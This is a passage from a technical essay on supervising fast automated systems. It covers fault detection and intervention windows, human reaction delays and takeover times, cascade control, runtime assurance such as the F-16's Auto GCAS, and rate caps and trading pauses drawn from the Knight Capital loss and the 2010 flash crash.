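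An average delay that meets the deadline isn't enough, because many individual detections take longer than average. For safety-critical work, *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) counts a detection after the deadline as a miss, and aims to maximize the probability of detection before the deadline at a given false-alarm rate. Aircraft navigation standards similarly set a time to alert, a worst-case probability of missing a fault and a worst-case probability of a false alarm, according to *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021).

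CUSUM's optimality doesn't carry over to this goal. One alternative is the *finite moving average* test, which adds only the scores from the most recent window of readings. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) noted that the best test was then known only for a window of one reading, where it is Shewhart's test. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) examines which test is best for longer windows.

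### One case that passes and one that fails

Suppose an automatic controller keeps the deviation within x₀ until it fails without warning and leaves its actuator idle. A supervisor reads the actuator's current once a second, and a failure shifts the average reading by one standard deviation. Its test for this shift gives one false alarm per million readings, or one every 11.6 days. After an alarm, a person takes an assumed 10 seconds to decide (the next section covers how long people take), and a backup controller takes 5 seconds to act.

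The first plant has a doubling time of 10 seconds and an edge at 100x₀. Detection takes 27.6 seconds by the rule, so the backup acts after 42.6 seconds, well within the 66.4-second window. By then the deviation has grown to about 19x₀, and full correction brings it back to zero in about 3 seconds. Detection could take up to 51 seconds before it would be too late, and roughly 1% of failures would take longer than that to detect.

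The second plant also has an edge at 100x₀, but its deviation doubles every 5 seconds. Its window is 33.2 seconds, so the backup acts 9.4 seconds too late. The table shows the effect each change would have on its own.

| Change | Time until the backup acts (s) | Window (s) | Time to spare (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 33.2 | −9.4 |
| Make the decision automatic and instant | 32.6 | 33.2 | 0.6 |
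| Make the backup's actuator four times as strong | 42.6 | 43.2 | 0.6 |
| Keep normal deviations within x₀/4 | 42.6 | 43.2 | 0.6 |
| Accept a false alarm every 1,000 readings | 28.8 | 33.2 | 4.4 |
| Halve the sensor's noise | 21.9 | 33.2 | 11.3 |
| Slow the plant to a doubling time of 10 seconds | 42.6 | 76.4 | 33.8 |

The instant decision, the stronger actuator and the tighter operating limit are each not enough alone, because with 0.6 seconds to spare on average, the backup would still be too late for a large share of failures. Accepting more false alarms means one every 17 minutes, which few operators would tolerate. The better sensor is enough, because halving the noise makes each reading four times as informative.

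Slowing the plant helps most. It lengthens the doubling time and moves the edge out to 200x₀, because the same actuator can bring a slower plant back from further away. This often means avoiding conditions where the plant is fast. Chernobyl's rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts, where the reactor could become unstable, but Stein criticises the reactor's designers for relying on written rules without reliable hardware to enforce them.

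The supervisor could also watch the deviation itself, which gives more evidence as it grows. If the readings come every T seconds with noise of standard deviation σ, a test matched to exponential growth raises the alarm at a deviation of roughly

2σ √(pT ln γ)

On the first plant this is about twice the noise. A deviation that starts at the size of the noise takes about 11 seconds to detect, and one that starts at a tenth of that size takes about 42 seconds. The smaller one also takes about 33 seconds longer to reach the edge, so the time left after the alarm is nearly the same. For a fault of this kind, that time depends more on how far the edge lies above the noise than on how small the fault is at the start.

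### When the assumptions don't hold

According to *Quickest Change Detection*, the early theory assumed independent readings with known distributions before and after the change. In practice, the fault may differ from the one the designer expected. If a test is built for a shift of one standard deviation and the actual shift is half that size, the average score is exactly zero. The total then reaches the threshold only through chance variation, which takes about 170 readings if the false alarm rate is one per million readings. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 500. A test for upward shifts is also of little use against a downward one.

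Lorden's 1971 paper also dealt with faults of unknown size. His test tries every size above some minimum and keeps the one that best fits the readings. Its delay follows the same ln γ / I rule for whatever size occurs, although the search adds a smaller delay. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe later versions by Lorden and Pollak that estimate the size from earlier readings and need less computing. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) mentions two other approaches, averaging over the possible faults and designing for the least favourable one. All of these methods still need some description of what a fault might look like.

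Comparing duplicate equipment requires less knowledge of the fault. With three identical flight-control channels, the two healthy ones can outvote one that fails, and with five, three can outvote two. Stein explains that someone must still decide how far apart two channels may drift before one counts as faulty. If each channel adds up its own noisy errors, the difference between two healthy channels will eventually pass any threshold. Making the channels exchange data solves this, but if they all have the same design error, they will all produce the same wrong answer.

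Readings that aren't independent can be worse than a poorly chosen signature. If a slow sensor repeats each value for ten readings in a row, CUSUM counts the same evidence ten times, and a test designed to give a false alarm every million readings gives one roughly every 150. Sampling faster doesn't help if the extra readings repeat the same noise. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that the ln γ / I rule can still hold with some dependence, provided that the scores account for it and their average settles to a steady value. Engineers can check the false alarm rate by running the test on long records of normal operation and counting the alarms.

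The window is this long only if the intervention works. A backup that delivers half its rated strength shortens the window by one doubling time, and one that shares a power supply with the failed controller may do nothing. An intervention can also make matters worse at first. Investigators of the Chernobyl accident found that the graphite sections of the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction as the rods entered the core. Supervisors should therefore test the intervention regularly, under the conditions in which they would need it. If the backup fails to start once in a hundred attempts, it will fail to stop one fault in a hundred, however quickly supervisors detect them.

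## People as the slow part of the loop

The example in the previous section gave a person 10 seconds to decide how to respond to an alarm. Whether that is enough depends on the task. Someone who is already steering responds to a visible error within a few tenths of a second, while someone who has been watching a machine run itself may need many seconds just to work out what it is doing.

### Steering by eye

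Engineers long doubted that they could describe a pilot with control equations, because pilots adapt to the aircraft. During the Second World War, the British engineer Arnold Tustin measured how gunners aimed a power-driven gun. He described the gunner as a linear controller plus a remainder that resembled random noise. American engineers, notably Duane McRuer, later measured pilots in much the same way.

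In the standard experiment, a random-looking signal moves a dot on a screen away from a reference line, and the operator moves a stick to bring it back. The experimenter changes the plant, which determines how the dot responds to the stick, then compares the stick movements with the error.

People adapt to each plant. If the stick sets the dot's speed, which makes an integrating plant, they move it in proportion to the error. If the stick sets the dot's acceleration, they respond to how fast the error is changing. If it sets the dot's position directly, they act on the accumulated error. In all these cases, the person and the plant together behave in nearly the same way around the gain crossover frequency:

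L(iω) ≈ ωc e^(−iωτ)/(iω)

This is McRuer's *crossover model*, which describes the same loop as Budd's shower equation, with ωc in place of k. The operator makes up for whatever the plant lacks, so the whole loop acts as a delayed integrator.

The table gives delays and crossover frequencies that McRuer and others measured while operators followed a signal with frequencies up to 2.5 radians a second. The margins are calculated from the model.

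| What the stick sets | Delay (s) | Crossover (rad/s) | Phase margin | Delay margin (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dot's speed | 0.18 | 4.75 | 41° | 0.15 |
| The dot's speed, with an unstable pole at 2 per second | 0.13 | 4.9 | about 32° | about 0.12 |
| The dot's acceleration | 0.33 | 3.25 | 29° | 0.15 |

With the integrating plant, the human delay adds 4.75 × 0.18 = 0.855 radians of lag at the crossover frequency. This leaves a phase margin of π/2 − 0.855 = 0.716 radians, or 41 degrees. Dividing 0.716 by 4.75 gives a delay margin of 0.15 seconds. If the equipment added more delay than that, the operator would have to ease off. (A correction for extra lag at low frequencies takes another 1 to 6 degrees off the margins in the table.)

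Here ωcτ is 0.86, whereas Skogestad recommends 0.5 for an automatic controller on an integrating plant. So a person who is trying hard operates closer to instability than a cautious engineer would let an automatic controller operate.

The human delay varies with the task. Operators take about 0.2 seconds longer to respond to the error's rate of change than to its size. When the signal moves faster, they shorten their delay by roughly 0.08 seconds for each extra radian per second, mainly by tensing their muscles. Their delay was shortest on the unstable plant, where pτ was 0.26, just inside Åström's limit of 0.33 for a robust design. If the experimenter makes the stick more sensitive, operators move it less and the crossover frequency stays the same.

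People can't follow every signal accurately. For an integrating plant and a fairly slow signal, their typical error is about 0.58 ωi/ωc times the typical size of the signal, where ωi is the signal's highest frequency and ωc is the crossover frequency. At a crossover of 4.75 radians a second, the error is 12% if the signal's highest frequency is 1 radian a second and 30% if it is 2.5. If the signal gets much faster, operators follow it less closely, because trying to follow it more closely would increase the error.

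These figures come from practised, motivated people with one error to watch and nothing else to do, so they are close to the best anyone can manage. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture on pilots gives a typical human delay of 0.1 to 0.25 seconds. With a phase margin of 45 degrees, a 0.1-second delay allows a crossover frequency of 7.9 radians a second, and a 0.25-second delay allows 3.1.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

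If an aircraft uses up the pilot's delay margin, the pilot's own corrections can keep it oscillating, which engineers call *pilot-induced oscillation*. Each correction may be right for what the pilot sees at the time, as with the bather in the shower, even though the name suggests the pilot is at fault.

On 26 October 1977, NASA's space shuttle prototype *Enterprise* made its fifth free flight and its first landing on a concrete runway. The pilot, Fred Haise, came in fast and tried to touch down at a set point. As he corrected, the nose began to pitch up and down, and after a bounce the orbiter also rolled from side to side. The motion died away when he relaxed pressure on the stick.

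Computers between the stick and the control surfaces added delay, and the surfaces could move only at a limited speed. As in Stein's simulated aircraft, the speed limit adds lag only to large, rapid movements. If the pilot moves the stick in a sine wave that requires twice the surface's maximum speed, the surface moves back and forth at full speed, 38 degrees behind the command. That lag would use up nearly all of the 41-degree phase margin in the table. If the command requires three times the maximum speed, the lag is 58 degrees.

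The surface also moves less than the pilot asked for, which by itself would make the loop more stable. But a pilot who gets a weak response close to the ground is likely to pull harder, which increases the lag. An aircraft can therefore handle well on most flights and still oscillate on a landing that requires precision.

NASA reproduced the problem in 1978 with an F-8 fighter whose digital controls could add artificial delay. It then added a filter to the shuttle's controls that reduced the effect of the stick when the pilot moved it rapidly back and forth.

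### Balancing a stick

An upright stick is unstable enough that balancing it tests how people cope with their own delay. They may respond to what the stick's angle and its rate of change were a fraction of a second earlier. They may instead predict the present angle from a mental model and the commands already on their way to the muscles, like the controllers in the section on prediction. Or they may correct only now and then and let the stick drift in between.

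In *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019), 27 novices balanced a stick on a computer screen by moving a mouse. The equipment took 122 milliseconds to respond, and the experimenters added delay in steps of 50 milliseconds. To measure the human delay, they made the stick vanish for half a second and timed the first correction after it reappeared. In a sample recording, the correction came about 270 milliseconds after the stick reappeared.

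The shortest stick people could balance grew with the square of the total delay. Delayed feedback of the angle and its rate of change leads to the same pattern, with a theoretical minimum length of

L = ¾ gτ²

At a delay of 0.2 seconds, the shortest stick a person could balance in theory is 29 centimetres long. Nobody could balance a stick that short in practice, because it leaves no room for error. If a person's response to the stick's angle may be 10% too strong or too weak, the minimum rises to 69 centimetres.

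Kovacs and colleagues estimate, from the stick lengths people managed to balance, that the average error in the response was at most 14% if it came only from the angle, or at most 40% if it came only from the angle's rate of change. Either figure corresponds to a shortest stick about 2.8 times the theoretical minimum. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from imprecision, and the delay makes its effects worse.

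In *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023) tested whether people predict by asking 31 people to balance a 90-centimetre stick hinged to a cart on a one-metre rail. Twenty-five had never tried it, and six had practised for 15 weeks. The researchers recorded the motion 120 times a second, then simulated delayed feedback and prediction with many settings to find those that best matched each person's movements.

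The delayed-feedback model fitted both groups better than the prediction model, which fitted poorly at every delay. With delayed feedback, the delays were between 170 and 230 milliseconds for everyone. The researchers checked their method on data simulated with delayed feedback, and it recovered the right settings. They didn't report the same check on data simulated with prediction, so it is less clear that the method would have recognised people who predict.

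Practice barely changed the delay, which averaged 190 milliseconds in the practised group and 194 in the novices. But the practised group responded to much slower changes in the angle and put less effort into keeping the cart near the middle of the rail. In the fitted models, their deviations also died out more than twice as fast.

All 31 people kept the stick up for 30 seconds, even though few engineers would accept such a loop. The stick's unstable pole is about 4.1 per second, so an uncorrected lean doubles every 0.17 seconds, less than the human delay. The product of the pole and the delay, pτ, is about 0.8, more than twice Åström's limit for a robust design. At that value, no linear controller could get the sensitivity peak below 2.2.

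People may, however, use prediction when balancing a stick on a fingertip. Nagy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which expert fingertip balancers did so. They suggest that people are poor at judging a lean towards or away from themselves, and use prediction to make up for the missing information. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* (2024) also models the balancer as a predictor, but assumes this instead of testing it against delayed feedback.

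There is also evidence that people correct only occasionally. *Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* (2016) describes fingertips that alternate between staying almost still and making large corrections. The sample recordings from the rail didn't show the statistical pattern that usually goes with occasional correction, but the delayed-feedback model that fitted them doesn't respond to angles and speeds too small to notice, so it also corrects only part of the time.

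In *Balancing with Vibration*, Milton, Ohira and colleagues (2009) had people balance a stick while standing on a platform that vibrated 15 to 50 times a second. Their average balancing time roughly doubled, but their neural delay did not shorten. A person's delay therefore limits which sticks they can balance but doesn't determine how well they balance them.

### Moving, waiting and looking again

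Someone on Earth operating a robot arm on the Moon waits several seconds to see the result of each movement. With a delay of 3.5 seconds added to the operator's own delay, an operator who corrected continuously would have to keep the crossover frequency below about 0.43 radians a second, less than a tenth of what people manage when they can see the result at once.

In the 1960s, William Ferrell at MIT studied how operators cope with delayed feedback. He used a simple remote arm that could move in two directions and grasp, with delays of up to about 3 seconds in the early tests. Ferrell (1965) reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators adopted a *move-and-wait* strategy without instruction. They made a movement without feedback, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one.

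The loop stays stable because nobody acts on an out-of-date picture, but the task takes longer. The total time is roughly the time the task takes without delay plus one delay for each wait, so Ferrell could predict it from tests with no delay. A 10-second task with five waits of 3.5 seconds takes about 27.5 seconds.

In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) tried this with a more capable arm that copied the operator's arm and hand movements in six directions. Three people watched on television as they used it to stack blocks, move a peg from one hole to another and lower a plate over a peg. To create the delay, Black ran a videotape from one recorder to another 26.25 inches away at 7.5 inches a second, so the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late.

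The strategy of moving and waiting worked here too, and completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay most affected the final positioning, which took a larger share of the total time than it did without delay. This suggests a guide or a wider hole could save more time than a faster arm, because the operator would need to look fewer times.

The habit of moving and then pausing is hard to suppress. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study of remote surgery with delays of up to 2.5 seconds, people began doing this in the early trials, and the experimenters had to impose a pace and a time limit to stop them.

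Moving and waiting works only if the plant stays where it is between movements. Blocks on a table stay in place, but the stick on the rail would fall during the first wait.

### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, who worked with Ferrell and supervised Black's thesis, concluded from these experiments that a computer at the remote end can do the steering when the delay makes it impossible for a person to steer continuously. The person then sends a goal such as "grasp the block" instead of each movement, and waits once per goal instead of once per movement. In later experiments, this helped both with a 3-second delay and with no delay.

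Sheridan called the arrangement *supervisory control*, and it now describes much of the work of pilots and power station operators. He divided the supervisor's job into five parts:

1. Plan what the machine should do.
2. Instruct it.
3. Monitor what it does.
4. Intervene when something goes wrong.
5. Learn from the result.

The person no longer has to keep up with the plant from moment to moment. But to intervene, they have to join a fast loop from outside, often just when it has stopped behaving as expected.

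### Taking over from automation

Most measurements of how long people take to take over from an automated system come from driving. In a typical simulator test, the car drives itself until an alarm goes off, and the experimenters time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of these takeovers. The average takeover time was just under 3 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already been through a takeover, and when the alarm used sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a phone or tablet.

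People take longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers take back control at 70 miles an hour with no emergency ahead. With no other task to distract them, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. If a system gave everyone 5 seconds, many drivers would still be checking the road when the time ran out, and some of them would take over before they were ready.

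Drivers also need time to steady their steering after they take over, and Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that this took 35 to 40 seconds. During that time the driver is part of the loop but isn't yet controlling the car well, so a takeover time that ends when the driver first touches the wheel leaves out most of the delay.

A driver can meet an expected alarm with a prepared response. Working out an unexpected situation takes much longer, and the person may never succeed. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Within about a second, one of the pilots announced that he had the controls. He then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that the wings lost much of their lift. The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and French investigators concluded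 that the crew never understood they were in a stall.

The pilot's reaction time was short enough for this loop, but the estimate of the aircraft's state was wrong for most of those four minutes, so quicker reactions wouldn't have helped. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation can make estimating the state harder, because it takes away the everyday practice that operators need when the automation fails.

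A calculation of the intervention window therefore cannot use a single number for human delay. Ten seconds is plenty of time to press a stop button when an alarm has only one meaning, but it is probably too short if the person first has to find out which of several systems is wrong.

### Watching for rare events

Without an alarm, a supervisor has to notice a fault before responding to it. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in their watch. He had servicemen watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in equal steps, and asked them to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

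This *vigilance decrement* is a problem for supervision because most of it appeared within the first hour, well before the end of an ordinary shift. It tends to be worse when the signals are rare and hard to see, as the early signs of a fault in a reliable machine often are.

A person who misses the early signs of a fault may still notice it as it grows, but by then there is less time to respond. Fatigue doesn't affect a statistical test such as CUSUM, so it makes sense to use the test to monitor for the faults it can detect and have the person judge what an alarm means.

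### How many machines one person can manage

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple estimate in 2003. If a machine can run unattended for a time N and then needs a person's attention for a time A, one person can look after

N/A + 1

machines. With 5 minutes unattended and 30 seconds of attention, the answer is 11.

This works only if no two machines need help at the same time. If both times vary at random around those averages (with exponential distributions), several machines will sometimes need help at once. With 11 machines, each request then waits 64 seconds on average before the person gets to it. With 6 machines, the average wait is 19 seconds, even though the person is busy only about half the time.

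The wait counts as delay like any other. The first plant in the previous section had about 24 seconds to spare. A supervisor with 6 such machines would on average reach a failed one just in time, though many individual waits would be too long, and a supervisor with 11 would usually be too late. Faults with a common cause lengthen the queue because they arrive together. The same arithmetic applies to a person who oversees several AI agents, if each agent occasionally stops to ask for help.

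The number of machines one person can supervise varies widely between experiments, depending on how much the machines do by themselves. In a simulation that Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published in 2007, operators redirected missiles in flight to new targets. They did about as well with 12 missiles as with 8, but clearly worse with 16. In a 2021 field exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots and was overloaded for short periods. The supervisor mostly gave orders to groups of robots and couldn't have followed each one closely enough to catch its mistakes.

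## Putting fast automatic limits under slow supervision

In Sheridan's supervisory control, a person sets the goals and automatic equipment controls the process to meet them. Engineers build this by nesting two control loops. The fast inner loop keeps the plant within bounds, and the slow outer loop sets the inner loop's targets and limits.

### Cascade control

In *cascade control*, the output of the outer loop is the target of the inner loop. In a steam-heated tank, for example, a temperature controller sets the target steam flow, and a flow controller adjusts the valve to meet it. If the steam pressure drops, the flow controller restores the flow before the temperature has changed much.

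The same arrangement lets a slow supervisor manage an unstable plant. Take x′ = px + u with a doubling time of half a second, so p is 1.39 per second. With a delay of ten seconds, a deviation doubles 20 times before the supervisor's correction arrives, and the sensitivity peak of any linear controller is at least a million. Now add a fast controller that applies u = −3px + 2pr, where r is a target. If its own delay is negligible, the plant becomes

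x′ = −2p(x − r)

The deviation from r now shrinks with a time constant of 0.36 seconds, and the supervisor only has to choose r.

Suppose a constant push holds x slightly off the goal, and the supervisor adjusts r at a rate proportional to the error they see. Because x follows r almost at once, the error again follows the shower equation, now with a delay of ten seconds. Skogestad's setting, kτ = 0.5, gives a gain of 0.05 per second, which removes most of the offset within a minute.

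How much faster the inner loop has to be follows from a short calculation. Let the inner loop follow its target at rate a, and let the outer loop adjust that target at rate k, with no delay in either:

x′ = a(r − x),  r′ = k(goal − x)

The poles of the combined system are

λ = [−a ± √(a² − 4ak)]/2

The combined system doesn't oscillate if the inner loop's rate, a, is at least four times the outer loop's rate, k, because its characteristic roots are then real. The plant overshoots a new goal by 16% if the two loops are equally fast, and by 44% if the inner loop is only a quarter as fast as the outer one. With two lags of 1/a in the inner loop instead of one, the system becomes unstable once k exceeds 2a. Engineers commonly want the inner loop to be 5 to 10 times as fast as the outer one, which leaves room for lags and delays that the model omits.

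This is a case of *time-scale separation*. Write x for the slow variables and z for the fast ones:

x′ = f(x, z),  εz′ = g(x, z)

When ε is small, z settles before x has moved much. The designer can then solve g = 0 for z, substitute the result into the first equation and analyse the slow system alone. Andrey Tikhonov proved in 1952 that this approximation becomes accurate as ε shrinks, provided the fast part is stable when the slow variables are held fixed. Slow supervision therefore can't stabilise an inner loop that is unstable by itself.

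The separation also fails when the inner loop's actuator reaches its limit. The plant then stops following the target, while the outer loop keeps moving the target further away. Until that point, a good inner loop hides a growing fault by correcting for it, so a supervisor should be able to see both whether the plant is on target and how much of the actuator's range is in use.

### A trusted backup that takes over at a boundary

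Sometimes the fast controller is too complicated to trust, because it is a person under stress or software that nobody can fully check. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how to put a simpler safeguard between such a controller and the plant.

The *constraint set* contains the states that break no safety rule at this moment. The *safe set* contains the states from which the plant, under a particular controller, will never break one. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

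*Runtime assurance* keeps the plant in the safe set as follows:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts where the plant would be after carrying it out.
3. If a simple backup controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the command passes unchanged.
4. If not, the backup's command replaces it.
5. When the plant is well inside the safe set again, the monitor returns control to the primary controller.

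In the *Simplex* architecture, the backup takes over from the primary controller. An active set invariance filter instead changes the primary controller's command, and only as much as safety requires. With either, engineers have to prove the safety of only the monitor and the backup, and the proof stays valid when someone replaces the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. The proof is also based on a model of the plant, and no longer holds if the real plant differs too much from that model.

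The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters works this way, with the pilot as the primary controller. According to Shapiro's US Air Force article *Point of Recovery*, the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at 5 g and then hands back control.

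The Air Force ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots fly low on purpose and would soon want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system must therefore wait until almost the last moment to intervene, which is possible only because the delay is so short.

By a rough estimate, a jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 470 metres of height in a 5 g pull-up, plus another 177 metres for every second of delay. If rolling upright takes one second, an automatic system can wait until the jet is about 640 metres above the ground. A warning that gives the pilot five more seconds to respond has to sound at about 1,530 metres, where many harmless dives would set it off.

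In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor in another jet radioed "two recover" three times. The instructor had seen the problem and knew what the student should do, but he could not control the student's aircraft. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

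The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both pilot counts exceed the 10 lives the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes.

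Shapiro reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure before the system entered service. If those tests were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. That is excellent for a last resort, but far above the one in a billion allowed for civil aviation's most critical functions.

A backup of this kind suits a plant with a simple way back to safety, such as climbing or braking, and sensors good enough to show when to take it. It fails if the boundary is in the wrong place or the backup depends on equipment that has also failed. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), written after the crash of a Taiwanese F-16, a former F-16 instructor pointed out that Auto GCAS takes data from the aircraft's mission computer and can't act if that computer is down.

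### Limits on rate and size

Where no single manoeuvre restores safety, a designer can limit how much the machine may do before someone stops it. If each act can do harm of at most s, the machine can perform at most r acts a minute, and a supervisor needs T minutes to stop it, the total harm is at most

s × r × T

A program that can send two payments a minute of up to $500 each can lose at most $30,000 in half an hour. A cap on the total is also useful because losses may continue for much longer than planned if nobody notices them.

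Knight Capital, a US broker, had some limits of this kind but hadn't connected them to anything that could stop its trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an abandoned function, and the missed server still contained that function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signalled to the function that an order was complete, so once started, the function kept buying or selling.

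On 1 August 2012 the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

| Missing control | What happened |
|---|---|
| A second technician to check the installation | One server kept the old code |
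| Alerts for staff before trading began | The system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | The router kept trading for customers whose orders it had already filled |
| An automatic stop linked to the firm's financial limits | An account with a $2 million limit went on filling up |
| A procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | Staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading |

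The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. An automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have tripped in roughly a second.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there too. The staff had a poor estimate of the system's state, and acting on it amplified the fault. They would not have needed an estimate to follow an order to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards.

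Caps on rate and size work well when actions are numerous and individually small, and their harm is roughly proportional to their size. They work badly when one small action can be disastrous, or when several accounts each stay under their own cap while the total grows. Caps can also slow corrections. For instance, the limit on how fast the space shuttle's control surfaces could move added lag to the pilot's control loop when he could least tolerate it.

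### Automatic pauses

A pause stops everything for a while, so it can work even if no one knows which act was wrong. The best-known example comes from the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, which began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The timeline below follows the official account as given in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2010).

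| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic rule pauses trading in the contract |
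| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its price before the fall |

The selling algorithm was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When its sales led other traders to pass contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, and the algorithm sold faster. It had a measurement, a target and a correction, but it measured the wrong quantity. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same fund group, done partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price into account, had taken more than five hours.

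The journal version of *The Flash Crash* explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange matched none of them. An auction then set the price at which trading restarted. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, but very long for trading programs. The pause broke the loop between falling prices and hurried selling, and let new buy orders collect. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse, and recommended wider use of short pauses followed by an orderly reopening. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, though the timing makes it likely. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

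Other automatic pauses on the same afternoon did damage. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. This was reasonable for each firm, but according to MarketWatch's summary of the official findings, so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from where they had started, some at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed. Euromoney's *FX comment* reported the regulators' preliminary hypothesis that slowing trade only on the New York Stock Exchange had also made things worse, because orders could go elsewhere.

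A pause therefore works when stopping is safe and all parts of the coupled system can stop together. It is unsuitable for an aircraft in flight or anything else that keeps moving when its controller stops.

### Market pauses today

US exchanges now combine limits with pauses. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, describes price bands set a fixed percentage above and below each share's average price over the previous five minutes. No trade may take place outside the bands. If the price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The exchange can extend the pause by another five minutes under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan. The bands prevent isolated bad trades without stopping the market, and the pause allows for cases where the share's value has changed.

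Separate rules can halt the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day, according to the SEC. The 2010 flash crash did not trigger any of the market-wide halts then in force.

In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the 7% rule halted the market four times. The World Federation of Exchanges studied prices around those halts and found that returns steadied on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). The federation represents the exchanges that run these halts, and with only four halts, it is hard to separate their effect from whatever else calmed the market.

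Economists worry most about a side effect called the *magnet effect*, in which traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, pushing the price towards the threshold. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a 2024 theoretical model that a market-wide halt can raise volatility and make the price more likely to reach the threshold as it gets close. China's experience in January 2016 fits this. Its new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. Because the thresholds were so close together, sellers had a strong reason to hurry once trading resumed. The American thresholds are further apart, which should weaken the effect, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

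### Approval gates as queues

A supervisor can require approval before an irreversible act. The machine prepares a request and waits, and it proceeds only if a reviewer approves. This approval gate keeps a slow review from letting harm through, but it also reduces throughput, and queueing theory shows how large that reduction can become.

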